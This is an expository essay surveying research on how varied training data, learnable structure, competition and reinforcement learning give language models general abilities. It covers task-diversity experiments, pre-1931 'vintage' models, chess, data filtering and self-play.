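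The researchers trained agents on random sequences of moves in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents succeeded at longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment. It also shows that goals combining just two subgoals are varied enough if they are deep enough.

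The theorem describes what an agent must know if it is already competent, so it does not show that varied training will produce competence. It also does not show that the agent plans with its knowledge, only that the agent's choices contain the information. The theorem can also fail to guarantee accurate knowledge of rare transitions, because an error that is small in absolute terms can be several times the size of a small probability. A pretrained language model is not an agent of this kind until someone gives it goals. The theorem applies most directly to models that developers train to complete long tasks.

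The theorem weakens one argument for the social reply to Wallace. Richens and colleagues observe that the goals in the theorem are simple navigation problems for a single agent, and that a world model acquired this way could support reasoning about causes, other minds and imagined situations. Explaining human intelligence may then not require rivalry or scarce resources. That conclusion also assumes that our ancestors faced enough long, varied problems to require an accurate model, which the theorem does not address.

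### How many tasks it takes to learn a method

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. For example, a user might show a model three English words with their translations in an invented code, then ask it to translate a fourth. Studying this ability is a good way to test the varied-data explanation because researchers can control exactly how many tasks a model trains on.

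The standard experiment comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a list w of eight numbers that determined an output y from an input x of eight numbers:

y = w·x + noise.

The researchers drew M such lists at random, each defining one task, and trained a small transformer on 128 million sequences. Each sequence contained up to 16 new pairs of x and y generated from one randomly chosen task, and the model had to predict each y from the pairs before it. They then tested the model on new examples of the training tasks and on new tasks.

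Two methods served as standards of comparison. The recall method compares the examples with the M known tasks and averages those tasks, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the sum of the squared errors that the task would make on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. It is the best possible method for the training data. Ridge regression ignores the known tasks and estimates w from the examples alone:

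ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X and y here contain all the examples so far and I is the identity matrix. The σ² term pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. This is the best possible method when the tasks can be anything from the distribution that the researchers sampled.

The difference is easiest to see with one input instead of eight. Suppose the known tasks are y = x and y = 3x, σ² is 0.25, and the prompt contains a single example, x = 1 and y = 5. The recall method settles on a slope of 3, the closest known slope, and more examples like this one will not change this estimate. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 4 from the first example and 4.7 from four of them.

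With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the recall method, nearly perfect on the tasks it was trained on and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it did much better on new tasks than recall would allow, and with enough of them it matched ridge regression. Performance changed gradually, but the effect of additional training reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more sequences from the same tasks moved the model towards recall below the threshold and towards ridge regression above it.

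Raventós and colleagues stress that the recall method would have given a lower training loss at every number of tasks. Above the threshold, then, the model learned a general method that its objective did not require and even slightly penalized. This result goes further than the claim that a general method is the easiest way to do well in training.

A simple lack of memory does not seem to explain the result. Storing 32,768 tasks takes about 260,000 numbers, and a transformer of this size has roughly 1.6 million parameters. A model that merely remembered the tasks imprecisely should have behaved like a blurred version of the recall method, but this model outperformed even the best such version on new tasks. Other results do suggest that limited resources of some kind play a role. Weight decay, which removed the memorized sums in the addition experiment, lowered the threshold but also reduced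 accuracy somewhat. Among smaller transformers, those with more capacity needed more tasks before they generalized.

The threshold rose only moderately for harder problems, from about 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 inputs to 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the model cannot have succeeded by seeing examples from every part of it. This gives some support to the varied-data explanation, since no collection of text could cover every possible task either.

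### What the threshold measures

Later work suggests that the threshold depends on how fast a network memorizes its training tasks relative to how fast it learns the general method. Smaller transformers with too few tasks first approached ridge regression and then drifted back towards recall, whereas the addition network memorized first and generalized afterwards. With more tasks, the turning point came later, roughly in proportion to M^0.47. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that this is because more tasks slow down memorization, while the circuit for the general method takes about the same time to form. It also identifies a second threshold, at which the model probably runs out of capacity to represent and retrieve individual tasks.

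If models favour the general method because they learn it faster, memorization might catch up in a long enough training run. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller models for four times as long and found the diversity threshold unchanged. But *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) disputes their conclusion that models above the threshold only get closer to the general method. In its experiments, such models moved towards both methods at once, and in some settings they approached memorization faster. It argues that with further training, models would probably memorize more at every level of diversity it examined. Their generality may therefore depend partly on when training stops. Large language models typically see most of their text only once or a few times, which would favour the general method.

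Theoretical models of simplified networks reproduce the basic pattern. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training loss falls steadily regardless of the number of training tasks, but loss on new tasks rises when there are few training tasks and falls when there are many. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares learners that rely on fixed features with learners that adapt their features to the data. More varied training data improved both kinds of learner on new tasks. It also made the fixed-feature learners worse at their training tasks, while its main effect on the adaptive learners was the improvement on new tasks.

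Training tasks can vary in how widely they spread as well as in number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied both, measuring the spread as an angle. With few tasks, the models generalized poorly everywhere. With many tasks from a narrow range, they could solve new tasks within that range but not outside it. They did well both inside and outside the range only when trained on many tasks spread over an angle of about 120° or more. That angle hardly changed with the number of inputs or layers. By analogy, a million slightly different school arithmetic problems might teach a general method for school arithmetic and little else.

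How tasks are arranged within the data matters too. *Data distributional properties drive emergent in-context learning in transformers* (Chan et al., 2022) found in a toy setting that in-context learning required burstiness and many rare classes. Data are bursty if an item that appears once is likely to appear again soon, like a character's name in a novel. Both properties probably matter because a model has little chance to store anything about a rare name during training, but when the name appears in a burst, the preceding text usually contains what the model needs. Natural language has both properties, so training on it should favor learning from context even though nobody has divided the text into tasks.

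### Variety and structure

Data can be varied without containing anything useful to learn. Randomly shuffling the pixels within each of a million photographs produces a million different images with no spatial patterns to learn. By contrast, Conway's Game of Life produces recognizable objects from one short rule. On a grid of cells, a live cell survives only if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive only if it has exactly three. One object this rule produces is the glider, a group of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps.

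*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses such cellular automata to show why limited computation matters. An observer with unlimited time could apply the rule to every cell and would never need the idea of a glider. An observer that has to predict many steps ahead with little computation does better to learn what gliders are, how they move and what happens when they meet. In this way it can learn structures that nobody wrote into the rule. On this view, a complex process can produce rich internal models without varied tasks.

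Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. More precisely, it is the information in the model that gives the data the shortest description within a fixed amount of computation. A rough estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss, which is close to the regret that Yang and colleagues measured for image classifiers. Repetitive code has low epiplexity because a network learns it almost at once. Shuffled pixels also have low epiplexity because the loss starts high and stays there. Epiplexity is highest for data that a network keeps learning from for a long time.

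Finzi and colleagues report that epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a model absorbs, correlates with how well models handle unfamiliar data and helps to explain why pretraining on text transfers more broadly than pretraining on images. They also found cases in which presenting the same data in a different order gave a worse training loss but better transfer, so a lower loss does not always mean that a model has learned more that is useful elsewhere. They caution that epiplexity does not measure whether the absorbed structure is relevant to any particular task.

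Computer code shows why the distinction matters for pretraining. Finzi and colleagues contrast two kinds of code: algorithms, in which distant lines depend on one another, and configuration files full of random keys and file paths, from which a model can learn almost nothing. If training on code improves reasoning about other subjects, the likely reason is that some mechanism the model learns from code is useful elsewhere. Following a variable through a long program, for example, resembles keeping track of who holds the letter in a story. The addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that such reuse is possible in principle. But a mechanism for matching brackets would help little with a legal argument, so the benefit should depend on the kind of code and the kind of reasoning.

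Variety and structure probably work together. Structure in the data gives a network something useful to learn, and variety puts solutions that fit only one case at a disadvantage. The regression experiment held the structure constant and changed only the number of tasks, so it is good evidence that variety has its own effect. The two are much harder to separate in ordinary text, because adding a new subject usually adds both.

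### One general ability or many separate skills

If varied data produced a single general ability, models would differ mainly in how much of it they had, and their scores on unrelated tests would rise and fall together. Psychologists look for this pattern in human test scores and call the shared component a general factor, a single number for each person that predicts part of their performance on every test. Scores on different language-model benchmarks also tend to rise together, which is consistent with a general ability in the models but does not establish one.

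Correlated scores are weak evidence for a general ability, because models differ greatly in size and in how much text they train on. Suppose five models of increasing size score 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a law exam, and 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65 on a chemistry exam. The correlation is perfect, and one factor accounts for all the differences. But the models could be using completely separate knowledge for each exam, and the larger ones may just have learned more of both. The theory that models acquire discrete skills in order of frequency predicts this pattern without assuming any general ability.

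A more informative comparison would hold model size and the amount of training constant and vary the data. If models trained on more chemistry also improve at law, the two subjects have something in common. If the models get worse at law, the subjects are competing for the same parameters. Even an improvement in both subjects could come from a modest skill, such as reading exam questions better.

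GPT-4 does worse on ciphers that use uncommon shifts. Uneven failures like this are evidence against a single ability, and an overall score would hide them. But arithmetic in Llama 3-8B does not look like a set of isolated skills either, because many of the neurons involved serve more than one operation.

The results on task variety suggest why a model might learn several general methods rather than one. The regression models learned a method that covered every task of one form, including tasks very different from any they had seen, but all those tasks had the same structure. Law, chemistry and ciphers share much less. Varied text could therefore lead a model to learn many methods, each general within its own family of problems, along with some components that several families use. Learning one family would help with another to the extent that they share components. A model could excel at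 one family while failing at a problem that looks to a person like a slight variation on it.

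## Abilities that the training data did not contain

Sums, board games and ciphers all appear in ordinary training text, so training may have rewarded these abilities directly. It cannot have directly rewarded a skill that is newer than all of the text. A model trained only on old books, for example, cannot have practised programming in Python. If it can still learn some Python from a few examples, it resembles Wallace's foragers, who could learn mathematics without ever having had a use for it.

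### Teaching Python to a model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues chose this cutoff because works published before it are out of copyright in the United States. The training text therefore predates both Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and Python, which dates from 1991. Other groups have built similar "vintage" models, including Ranke-4B and Machina Mirabilis.

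The team tested a series of vintage models, trained with increasing amounts of computation, on HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python function. They compared each vintage model with a model of the same design trained on web text, which includes code. The prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. The score was the share of problems that a model would solve at least once in 100 tries.

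The vintage models solved some of the problems, but far fewer than the web-trained models did. The vintage models' score rose slowly but steadily with scale. Levine and colleagues published the scores as a chart without exact figures. The score axis ends at 25%, so even the web-trained models apparently solved no more than about a quarter of the problems.

Every correct solution from a vintage model was either a single line, such as a function that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "b" becomes "g" and "y" becomes "d". The model had to write the function that reverses the shift, and it did so by copying the code and changing one plus sign to a minus sign.

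Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, and it may, but the scoring is lenient. A model that made this change in only 3% of its attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. Ruling out luck would require knowing whether the model changed that sign more often than it made other small edits, such as replacing the 5 with another number. Levine and colleagues agree that the ability is still far from notable. A person who learns to program soon gets past one-line functions, so the surplus ability in these models is much smaller than the one that puzzled Wallace.

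Text from before 1931 could still have prepared the models for parts of the task. Algebra textbooks of that period explain that subtraction undoes addition, and any long text gives practice in picking up unfamiliar terms from context, a form of in-context learning. Training therefore rewarded some of the skills that Python requires, even though it did not reward Python itself.

The vintage models have disadvantages besides the lack of code. talkie-lm's page of downloadable models lists a web-trained counterpart to the largest one, *talkie 13b*, with the same design and amount of training computation. The two did about equally well on tests of language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

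Scanning errors may explain some of the rest. In separate experiments, models trained on old texts transcribed by conventional software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. In its software notes, talkie-lm also warns that the two bodies of text cover different mixes of subjects.

Some later text leaked into the training data. Modern documents sometimes carry the wrong date, and old books can have modern introductions or footnotes. The team used a filter to detect anachronistic phrases, but it did not catch everything. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters named Franklin Roosevelt as president and listed New Deal laws, and the larger model can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The leak was probably small, since talkie predicts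 descriptions of events after 1930 less well, especially events from the 1950s and 1960s. Nothing indicates that the training data contained Python, but the filter could also have missed a few pages about computers.

### Playing better than anyone in the training games

Training data can also contain examples of a skill but none at a certain level. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. Each model learned only from games by players rated below a certain limit. The models were never given the board or the rules, and they lost a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

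The model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500, and so did the one trained on players rated up to 1300. A player with a lead of 450 points can expect to score about 93% against the weaker player. These results depended on how the researchers chose moves from the model's predictions. They used a setting called temperature, which in its usual form changes each probability p to a value proportional to

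p^(1/τ),

where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the program picks moves with the probabilities that the model predicts. As τ approaches zero, it always picks the most likely move.

Suppose three players face the same three positions, each with one good move. Anna blunders only in position 1, Ben only in position 2 and Carla only in position 3, so each of them finds two good moves out of three. A model trained on their games gives the good move a probability of 2/3 in every position and the blunder 1/3. At a sampling temperature of τ = 1, it plays the good move two times out of three, as often as each player does. At τ = 0.5 the good move's probability rises to 4/5, and near zero the model plays all three positions correctly. Lowering the temperature in effect takes a majority vote among the players, which removes the errors that only one of them makes.

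The effect fails if the players make the same mistakes. If Anna and Ben both blundered in position 1, the blunder would have a probability of 2/3 there, and a low temperature would make the model play it every time. Shared mistakes may be why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random errors roughly explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. Consistent with this, players in the 1500 group varied less in their choice of move. The researchers could measure this variation only in common positions, mostly in openings and endgames.

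Voting cannot be the whole explanation, because almost every position after about move 15 appears only once in the data, with only one player's move. To combine different players' moves, the model has to treat similar positions alike, and its representation of the board presumably helps with this. The benefit of lowering the temperature came mainly from a few positions. Lowering it from 1 to nearly zero raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

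The training games contained good moves but no player who made them as consistently as the model did. Zhang and colleagues say they "do not present evidence that low temperature sampling leads to novel abstract reasoning". They also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but they did not test whether those models surpassed the people who wrote their training text.

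### Learning a method that the data's source never used

Averaging works only if some people in the data already make the right choice. A model can also learn a method that played no part in producing the data. Epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure that Finzi and colleagues introduced, helps to explain how. It is the length |P| of the program that minimizes the description length

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

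of the data X within a time limit. This limit is what allows the learned program to be longer than the one that generated the data.

One of their experiments uses sequences made from eight different symbols. For each sequence, the generating program makes a random table with one row per symbol, giving the probabilities of what comes after that symbol. To continue the sequence, it looks up the row for the latest symbol and draws from it. The model's input is the table with some rows missing, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols. The model can look up the probabilities in the rows it is given, but it has to estimate those in the missing rows from the sequence so far. For example, if C has appeared ten times and F has followed it seven times, F should get a probability of about 70% after the next C.

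The generating program never estimates anything because it always has the full table, just as the author of a detective novel never has to deduce the culprit from the clues. But when one to seven rows were missing, the trained transformers' final loss matched what a combination of lookup and estimation would achieve. Their epiplexity was also higher than when no rows or all rows were missing, where one method is enough.

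A learner with unlimited time could try every possible table and give more weight to those that fit the sequence. It would not need a separate method of estimation, just as it would not need the idea of a glider in the Game of Life. Trying every table would take far too long for a learner with limited time.

Another experiment tested the role of computation with a simpler cellular automaton, which has a single row of cells. Transformers that had to predict a much later row in one step learned more structure as their training computation increased. Transformers that could write out the rows in between did worse at first, but beyond a certain amount of training computation they suddenly did better. The amount of structure they had learned, measured as epiplexity, then fell sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. The models had apparently learned more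 elaborate structure to make up for computation they could not perform.

Finzi and colleagues give an example from chess of data that transfer better in a different order. When they put the final position of each game before its moves, the model had to infer the moves that led to that position, and it learned more structure. After fine-tuning, it was as good at chess puzzles as a model trained in the normal order and better at judging which side was ahead, a task that neither model was trained on during pretraining.

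Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer the learned program can be than the program that generated the data, but they have not proved it. The theory also explains a different kind of extra ability from talkie's. Estimating the missing rows lowers the training loss, so the objective rewards this method even though the source of the data never used it.

### Visual knowledge from text

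Models trained only on text learn something about how the world looks. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which such models wrote programs that drew objects and scenes. Vision models trained on these drawings then worked on real photographs. To find out which kinds of text this knowledge comes from, Han and colleagues pretrained language models on different mixtures of text and then gave each the same short training with images.

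To train the language model on images, the researchers connected it to a separate network that turns pictures into lists of numbers. They first trained the connection on a million images with captions, then trained the language model on 3.5 million questions and instructions, about 2 million of which included images. The final scores therefore measure how well training on text prepared a model to use images, not what it could do without any training on images.

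Text that involves reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, helped most, and scores on visual questions improved as its share of the pretraining text rose to 75%. A small amount of text describing objects, colours and spatial relations was also important, but adding more soon stopped helping. The best mixture contained about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. The mixture made only a modest difference, since average scores in the search for the best one ranged from 30.7% to 32.7%. When 7-billion-parameter models were trained on a trillion tokens each, a mixture chosen partly for vision scored 38.6% and one chosen for language alone scored 37.3%. The researchers used a single random seed throughout, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

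Reasoning and perception seemed to come from different sources. Reasoning text improved performance on visual reasoning tasks with all three image networks the researchers tried. Perception depended more on the image network and on training with images. No specialized kind of text consistently improved perception, and varied web text worked best, especially for recognizing small objects.

These experiments also bear on whether models have one general ability, because they include 105 models of the same size trained on different mixtures and sometimes different amounts of text. Scores on two groups of tests that rely heavily on perception correlated at 0.37, and scores on two groups that rely more on reasoning correlated at 0.33. Correlations between the perception and reasoning groups were very weak or slightly negative, which counts against a single general ability.

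Han and colleagues suggest that reasoning learned from text does not depend on the type of input. They asked models to explain their answers to visual questions and had another language model judge the explanations. Raising the share of code reasoning in the pretraining text from 0% to 100% increased the share of logically sound explanations from 4.5% to 9.5% and made the explanations more than six times as long. This shows some transfer, but over 90% of the explanations were still unsound, and the extra length may partly reflect the style of code.

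### Removing a subject from the training text

Deleting documents about a subject from the training text would achieve little if models could reconstruct that subject from the rest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this for biology that could have both peaceful and harmful uses. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on these topics, and tested them on questions that experts had designed as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

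The filter first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, which made up between 8% and 10% of the data. A milder version ran a classifier on the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those classified as safe.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to score each possible answer separately. Filtering had a weaker effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where a model can compare the answers and use clues in their wording. Picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original test right, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The researchers saw no drop in the filtered models' scores on tests of other knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

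The filtered models also substantially resisted relearning the missing knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. A few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining. But filtering did not remove the ability to use the information. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when the abstract was in the prompt.

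The study is better evidence about facts than about skills, because the questions did not test laboratory work or planning. Even the unfiltered model answered only about half of the standard test correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. A much larger model might infer more of the missing material from related subjects.

### What a model can and cannot work out

These results are consistent with each other if abilities consist partly of methods and partly of arbitrary facts. A model cannot deduce which mutation appeared in a particular experiment if the rest of its training text is equally compatible with four mutations, because a better general method will not supply the two missing bits of information. By contrast, a model can learn from algebra that subtraction undoes addition and apply this to a program, because the relation is the same in both.

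Python's keywords and punctuation are conventions that nobody could deduce from books published before 1931, so talkie needed examples in the prompt, just as the filtered biology models needed the abstracts. In both experiments, the model combined arbitrary details from the prompt with a method it had learned from other material. An ability can therefore arise without direct examples when most of its components are useful for predicting other text and the prompt or a little further training provides the rest.

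Having the components is not always enough, since the vintage models managed only one-line programs and small edits even when given examples. Writing a longer program requires combining many steps in the right order, and models of this size may not learn to do that without practice on similar tasks. The biology models' task was easier because it only required finding an answer in a passage, and ordinary text gives plenty of practice at reading. A cleaner comparison would remove a skill and a set of facts from the same body of text and test how much of each a model recovers.

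Filtering may remove dispositions less reliably than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point to other studies in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. Even after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that deleting a small number of documents can remove precise knowledge because it comes only from those documents, while a tendency such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge and can emerge without such documents. This is still a hypothesis, because the studies used different models and filters. If it is correct, developers can filter out dangerous facts but cannot rely on filtering to remove bad dispositions.

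## Competitive pressure and reinforcement learning

In the explanations so far, the training data stay the same however good the model becomes. The competitive explanation, which applies the social reply to Wallace to machine learning, is that ability grows furthest when the task changes in response to the learner. If the opponent keeps improving, there is no fixed level at which further progress stops helping.

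A simple calculation shows why the opponent has to keep up. Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and training strengthens a player's moves according to how far the result exceeds the player's usual score. If the learner wins with probability p, the variance of its score is

4p(1 − p).

If every game ends in a win (+1) or a loss (−1), the variance of the reward is 1 when the players are equal but only 0.04 when the learner wins 99% of the time. Once the learner has mastered a fixed opponent, it therefore learns almost nothing from further games. Competition also helps beginners, because even random play at tic-tac-toe usually produces a winner. Training then has something to reinforce from the start, whereas a hard mathematics problem gives no reward until the learner solves it.

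How far an improving opponent can drive a player's ability depends on the depth of the game. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw, so two perfect players have nothing left to learn from each other. Players can also cycle through strategies without getting better overall, as when someone answers rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock.

Next-token prediction has no opponent, because the text does not respond to the model. Competition could still affect language models through the people who wrote the text, developers and users choosing among finished models, or self-play after pretraining.

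### Competition among authors and among models

People competing with one another, such as chess players, litigants, advertisers and scientists racing to publish, produced much of the training text. A model predicts the transcript of a negotiation better if it can work out what each side wants and is hiding, so pretraining rewards some of the skills people need to compete. But the competition put pressure on the people who wrote the text, and it ended before training began. It can explain why the text contains clever moves to learn from, but it doesn't push the model to find better ones.

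Developers also choose among models, keeping the successful ones and building on them. Dalla Riva sets out what would make this a case of natural selection:

- Heredity: new models take over much of an earlier model, such as its parameters, design or training data.
- Variation: changes to what they inherit make models differ in which states of the world they keep apart.
- Selection: the better a whole model performs in use, the more likely developers are to copy it, fine-tune it or train a successor from it.

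On this view, gradient descent corresponds to the development of a single organism, and evolution happens only between one trained model and the next. Dalla Riva tested the idea on a population of small transformers, each of which inherited the share of its Lisp training code that kept its brackets. The models learned only by gradient descent, and those better at telling correct code from scrambled code had more descendants. Over 25 generations, selection improved the training data, raising the average share from 0.47 to 0.89.

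Selection of this kind matters because users care about distinctions that hardly affect the next token, such as whether a program works. Developers can respond by adding tasks that depend on such a distinction. Let s₀ measure how strongly the original text separates two states, s₁ how strongly the added tasks do, and ε the smallest separation that a model registers. If s₀ is below ε and s₁ above it, the model begins to tell the states apart when the added tasks make up more than

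α* = (ε − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

of its training. With s₀ = 0.01, s₁ = 0.41 and ε = 0.05, for example, the added tasks must exceed a tenth of the total.

Besides the three conditions, Dalla Riva's results about where selection leads assume that a model's success does not depend on which other models exist, and that the tasks stay much the same. His theory therefore describes a population approaching a fixed target, but the competitive explanation requires rivals to keep raising the standard. He considers his assumptions more plausible for his small transformers than for the commercial market. Selection among commercial models is also slow, since developers release a few major models a year while a single training run takes many thousands of gradient steps. It probably influences what developers train for much more than it explains how a model acquires any particular ability.

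### Self-play before language models

A model trained against copies of itself faces direct competitive pressure. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) credits two older projects with the idea that an improving opponent gives the learner a curriculum. The first, DeepMind's AlphaZero, started from random play and the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and by 2018 it had beaten the strongest existing programs at all three. The second was a simulated game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI published in 2019. The hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes, the seekers learned to climb over with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first. Both sides were rewarded only for hiding or seeking, not for using tools.

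These systems show that reinforcement learning can create abilities without examples to imitate. But AlphaZero's skill at chess is useful only for chess. Competition can explain general ability only if skills learned by beating an opponent carry over to problems that have no opponent, such as those in mathematics.

### Language models that play against themselves

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, tested this with three simple games: tic-tac-toe; Kuhn poker, in which each player holds one card from a deck of three and can bet a single chip; and Simple Negotiation, in which players trade resources without knowing how much the other values them. One language model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move, and received a reward only at the end of a game. The training included no mathematics problems.

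The two sides of a game may have unequal chances, so the researchers compared each result R with a running average b for the same game and side:

A = R − b.

If the player who moves first averages +0.4 and the other −0.4, subtracting each player's average from its reward makes a win count as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

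The table shows average scores on eight tests, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained models to imitate 25,000 games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
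| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised the first model's score to 43.4, so most of the gain did not require several games. Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to habits of reasoning. A language model judge found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the game records and 71% of the mathematics solutions from late in training. Calculations of expected value appeared in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions. The similar frequencies of case-by-case analysis do not prove transfer, since it is common in mathematics anyway.

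The most relevant control for the competitive explanation replaced the model's copy of itself with a fixed opponent. Training against random moves failed. Training against either of two fixed language models helped at first and then levelled off. By step 384, the model trained against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite was beating it 62.5% of the time, while the self-play model was winning 50.9% of games against a slightly earlier version of itself. A model that had stopped learning would also win half its games against itself, so these win rates don't establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that only the self-play model went on learning to reason. Gemini had not become too easy an opponent either, because the variance of the score is still 0.94 at a win rate of 62.5%. If the fixed opponent held the model back, the more likely reason is Liu and colleagues' own explanation that the model learned to exploit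 this opponent's particular weaknesses.

Attempts to repeat the result have produced smaller or less consistent gains. *Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) ran the official SPIRAL code on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's score on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, fell from 50% before training to 45% after, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The fall amounts to two problems, and the same rerun gained about 18 points on another mathematics test, so the replication failed only in part. Feng and colleagues also used a smaller computing setup and were promoting a rival method.

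Their criticism of pure self-play is that a win rewards "King beats Queen" as much as it rewards listing the cases and comparing their expected values. They had GPT-4 judge a sample of the game records, gave the rest the average scores for their batch, and changed the training signal to

A′ = A·φ + βψ,

where φ is higher for more abstract reasoning, ψ is higher for reasoning that deepens from turn to turn, and β sets the weight of ψ. With this change the model reached 60% on AMC-23. If that improvement holds up, it counts somewhat against the competitive explanation, because the extra gain came from a judge that rewarded general reasoning directly.

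*GameSmith* measures the gains from imitation and self-play separately. Li and colleagues first trained four models to imitate games that Qwen3-32B had played against itself, then trained them through self-play on the three SPIRAL games. On a set of 13 tests, imitation raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 45.5 to 60.6, and self-play raised it to 62.5. For the other three models, self-play added between 0.2 and 1.1 points. Imitating the same teacher on ordinary reasoning problems, with the same amount of text, raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 60.8, so imitation helped it about as much without games.

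The researchers then had a language model write 26 more games. With the number of game records fixed, raising the number of game families from 4 to 23 increased the average score after imitation from 59.1 to 63.5. These models faced no opponent, so the gain supports the varied-data explanation more than the competitive one. Self-play on the larger collection, with a better method of estimating each game's expected result, added another 0.3 to 2.8 points.

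Self-play seems to improve language models' reasoning, but most of SPIRAL's gains may have come from practice at writing out useful reasoning, which imitation also provides. This would explain why the gains were smallest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the DeepSeek model, which had already been trained further after pretraining. All the experiments used small models and simple games, so they are weak evidence of what longer competition in a deeper game might produce.

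### Practice with checkable answers

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning involves no opponent. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on checkable answers as the dominant way to develop large reasoning models after pretraining. The model writes a solution y to a problem x, and a program returns r = 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and r = 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the parameters θ to raise the average reward:

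J(θ) = E[r].

In a common version of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and training compares each result with the average for that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

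This training directly rewards the ability to solve such problems, but it has no opponent to keep raising the difficulty. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Composition-RL* that as a model improves on a fixed set of problems, it solves a growing share of them on every attempt, so fewer remain useful for training. They combined existing problems into harder ones, which improved reasoning in models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. Gradually combining more problems as training went on improved it further. Developers can therefore keep raising the difficulty without an opponent if they can make harder problems with known answers.

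### Success in one attempt and in many

A model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before this training can reinforce the solution. That raises the question of whether training creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to answer it by giving models many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

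1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose that a pretrained model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves seven of them 80% of the time and never solves the other three. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate has risen from 5% to 56%. With 24 or more attempts, the pretrained model solves more problems on average than the reinforcement-trained one. With 128, it almost certainly solves all ten, while the reinforcement-trained model still solves at most seven. A single attempt measures how reliable a model is, while many attempts measure how many problems it can solve at all, so the two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders.

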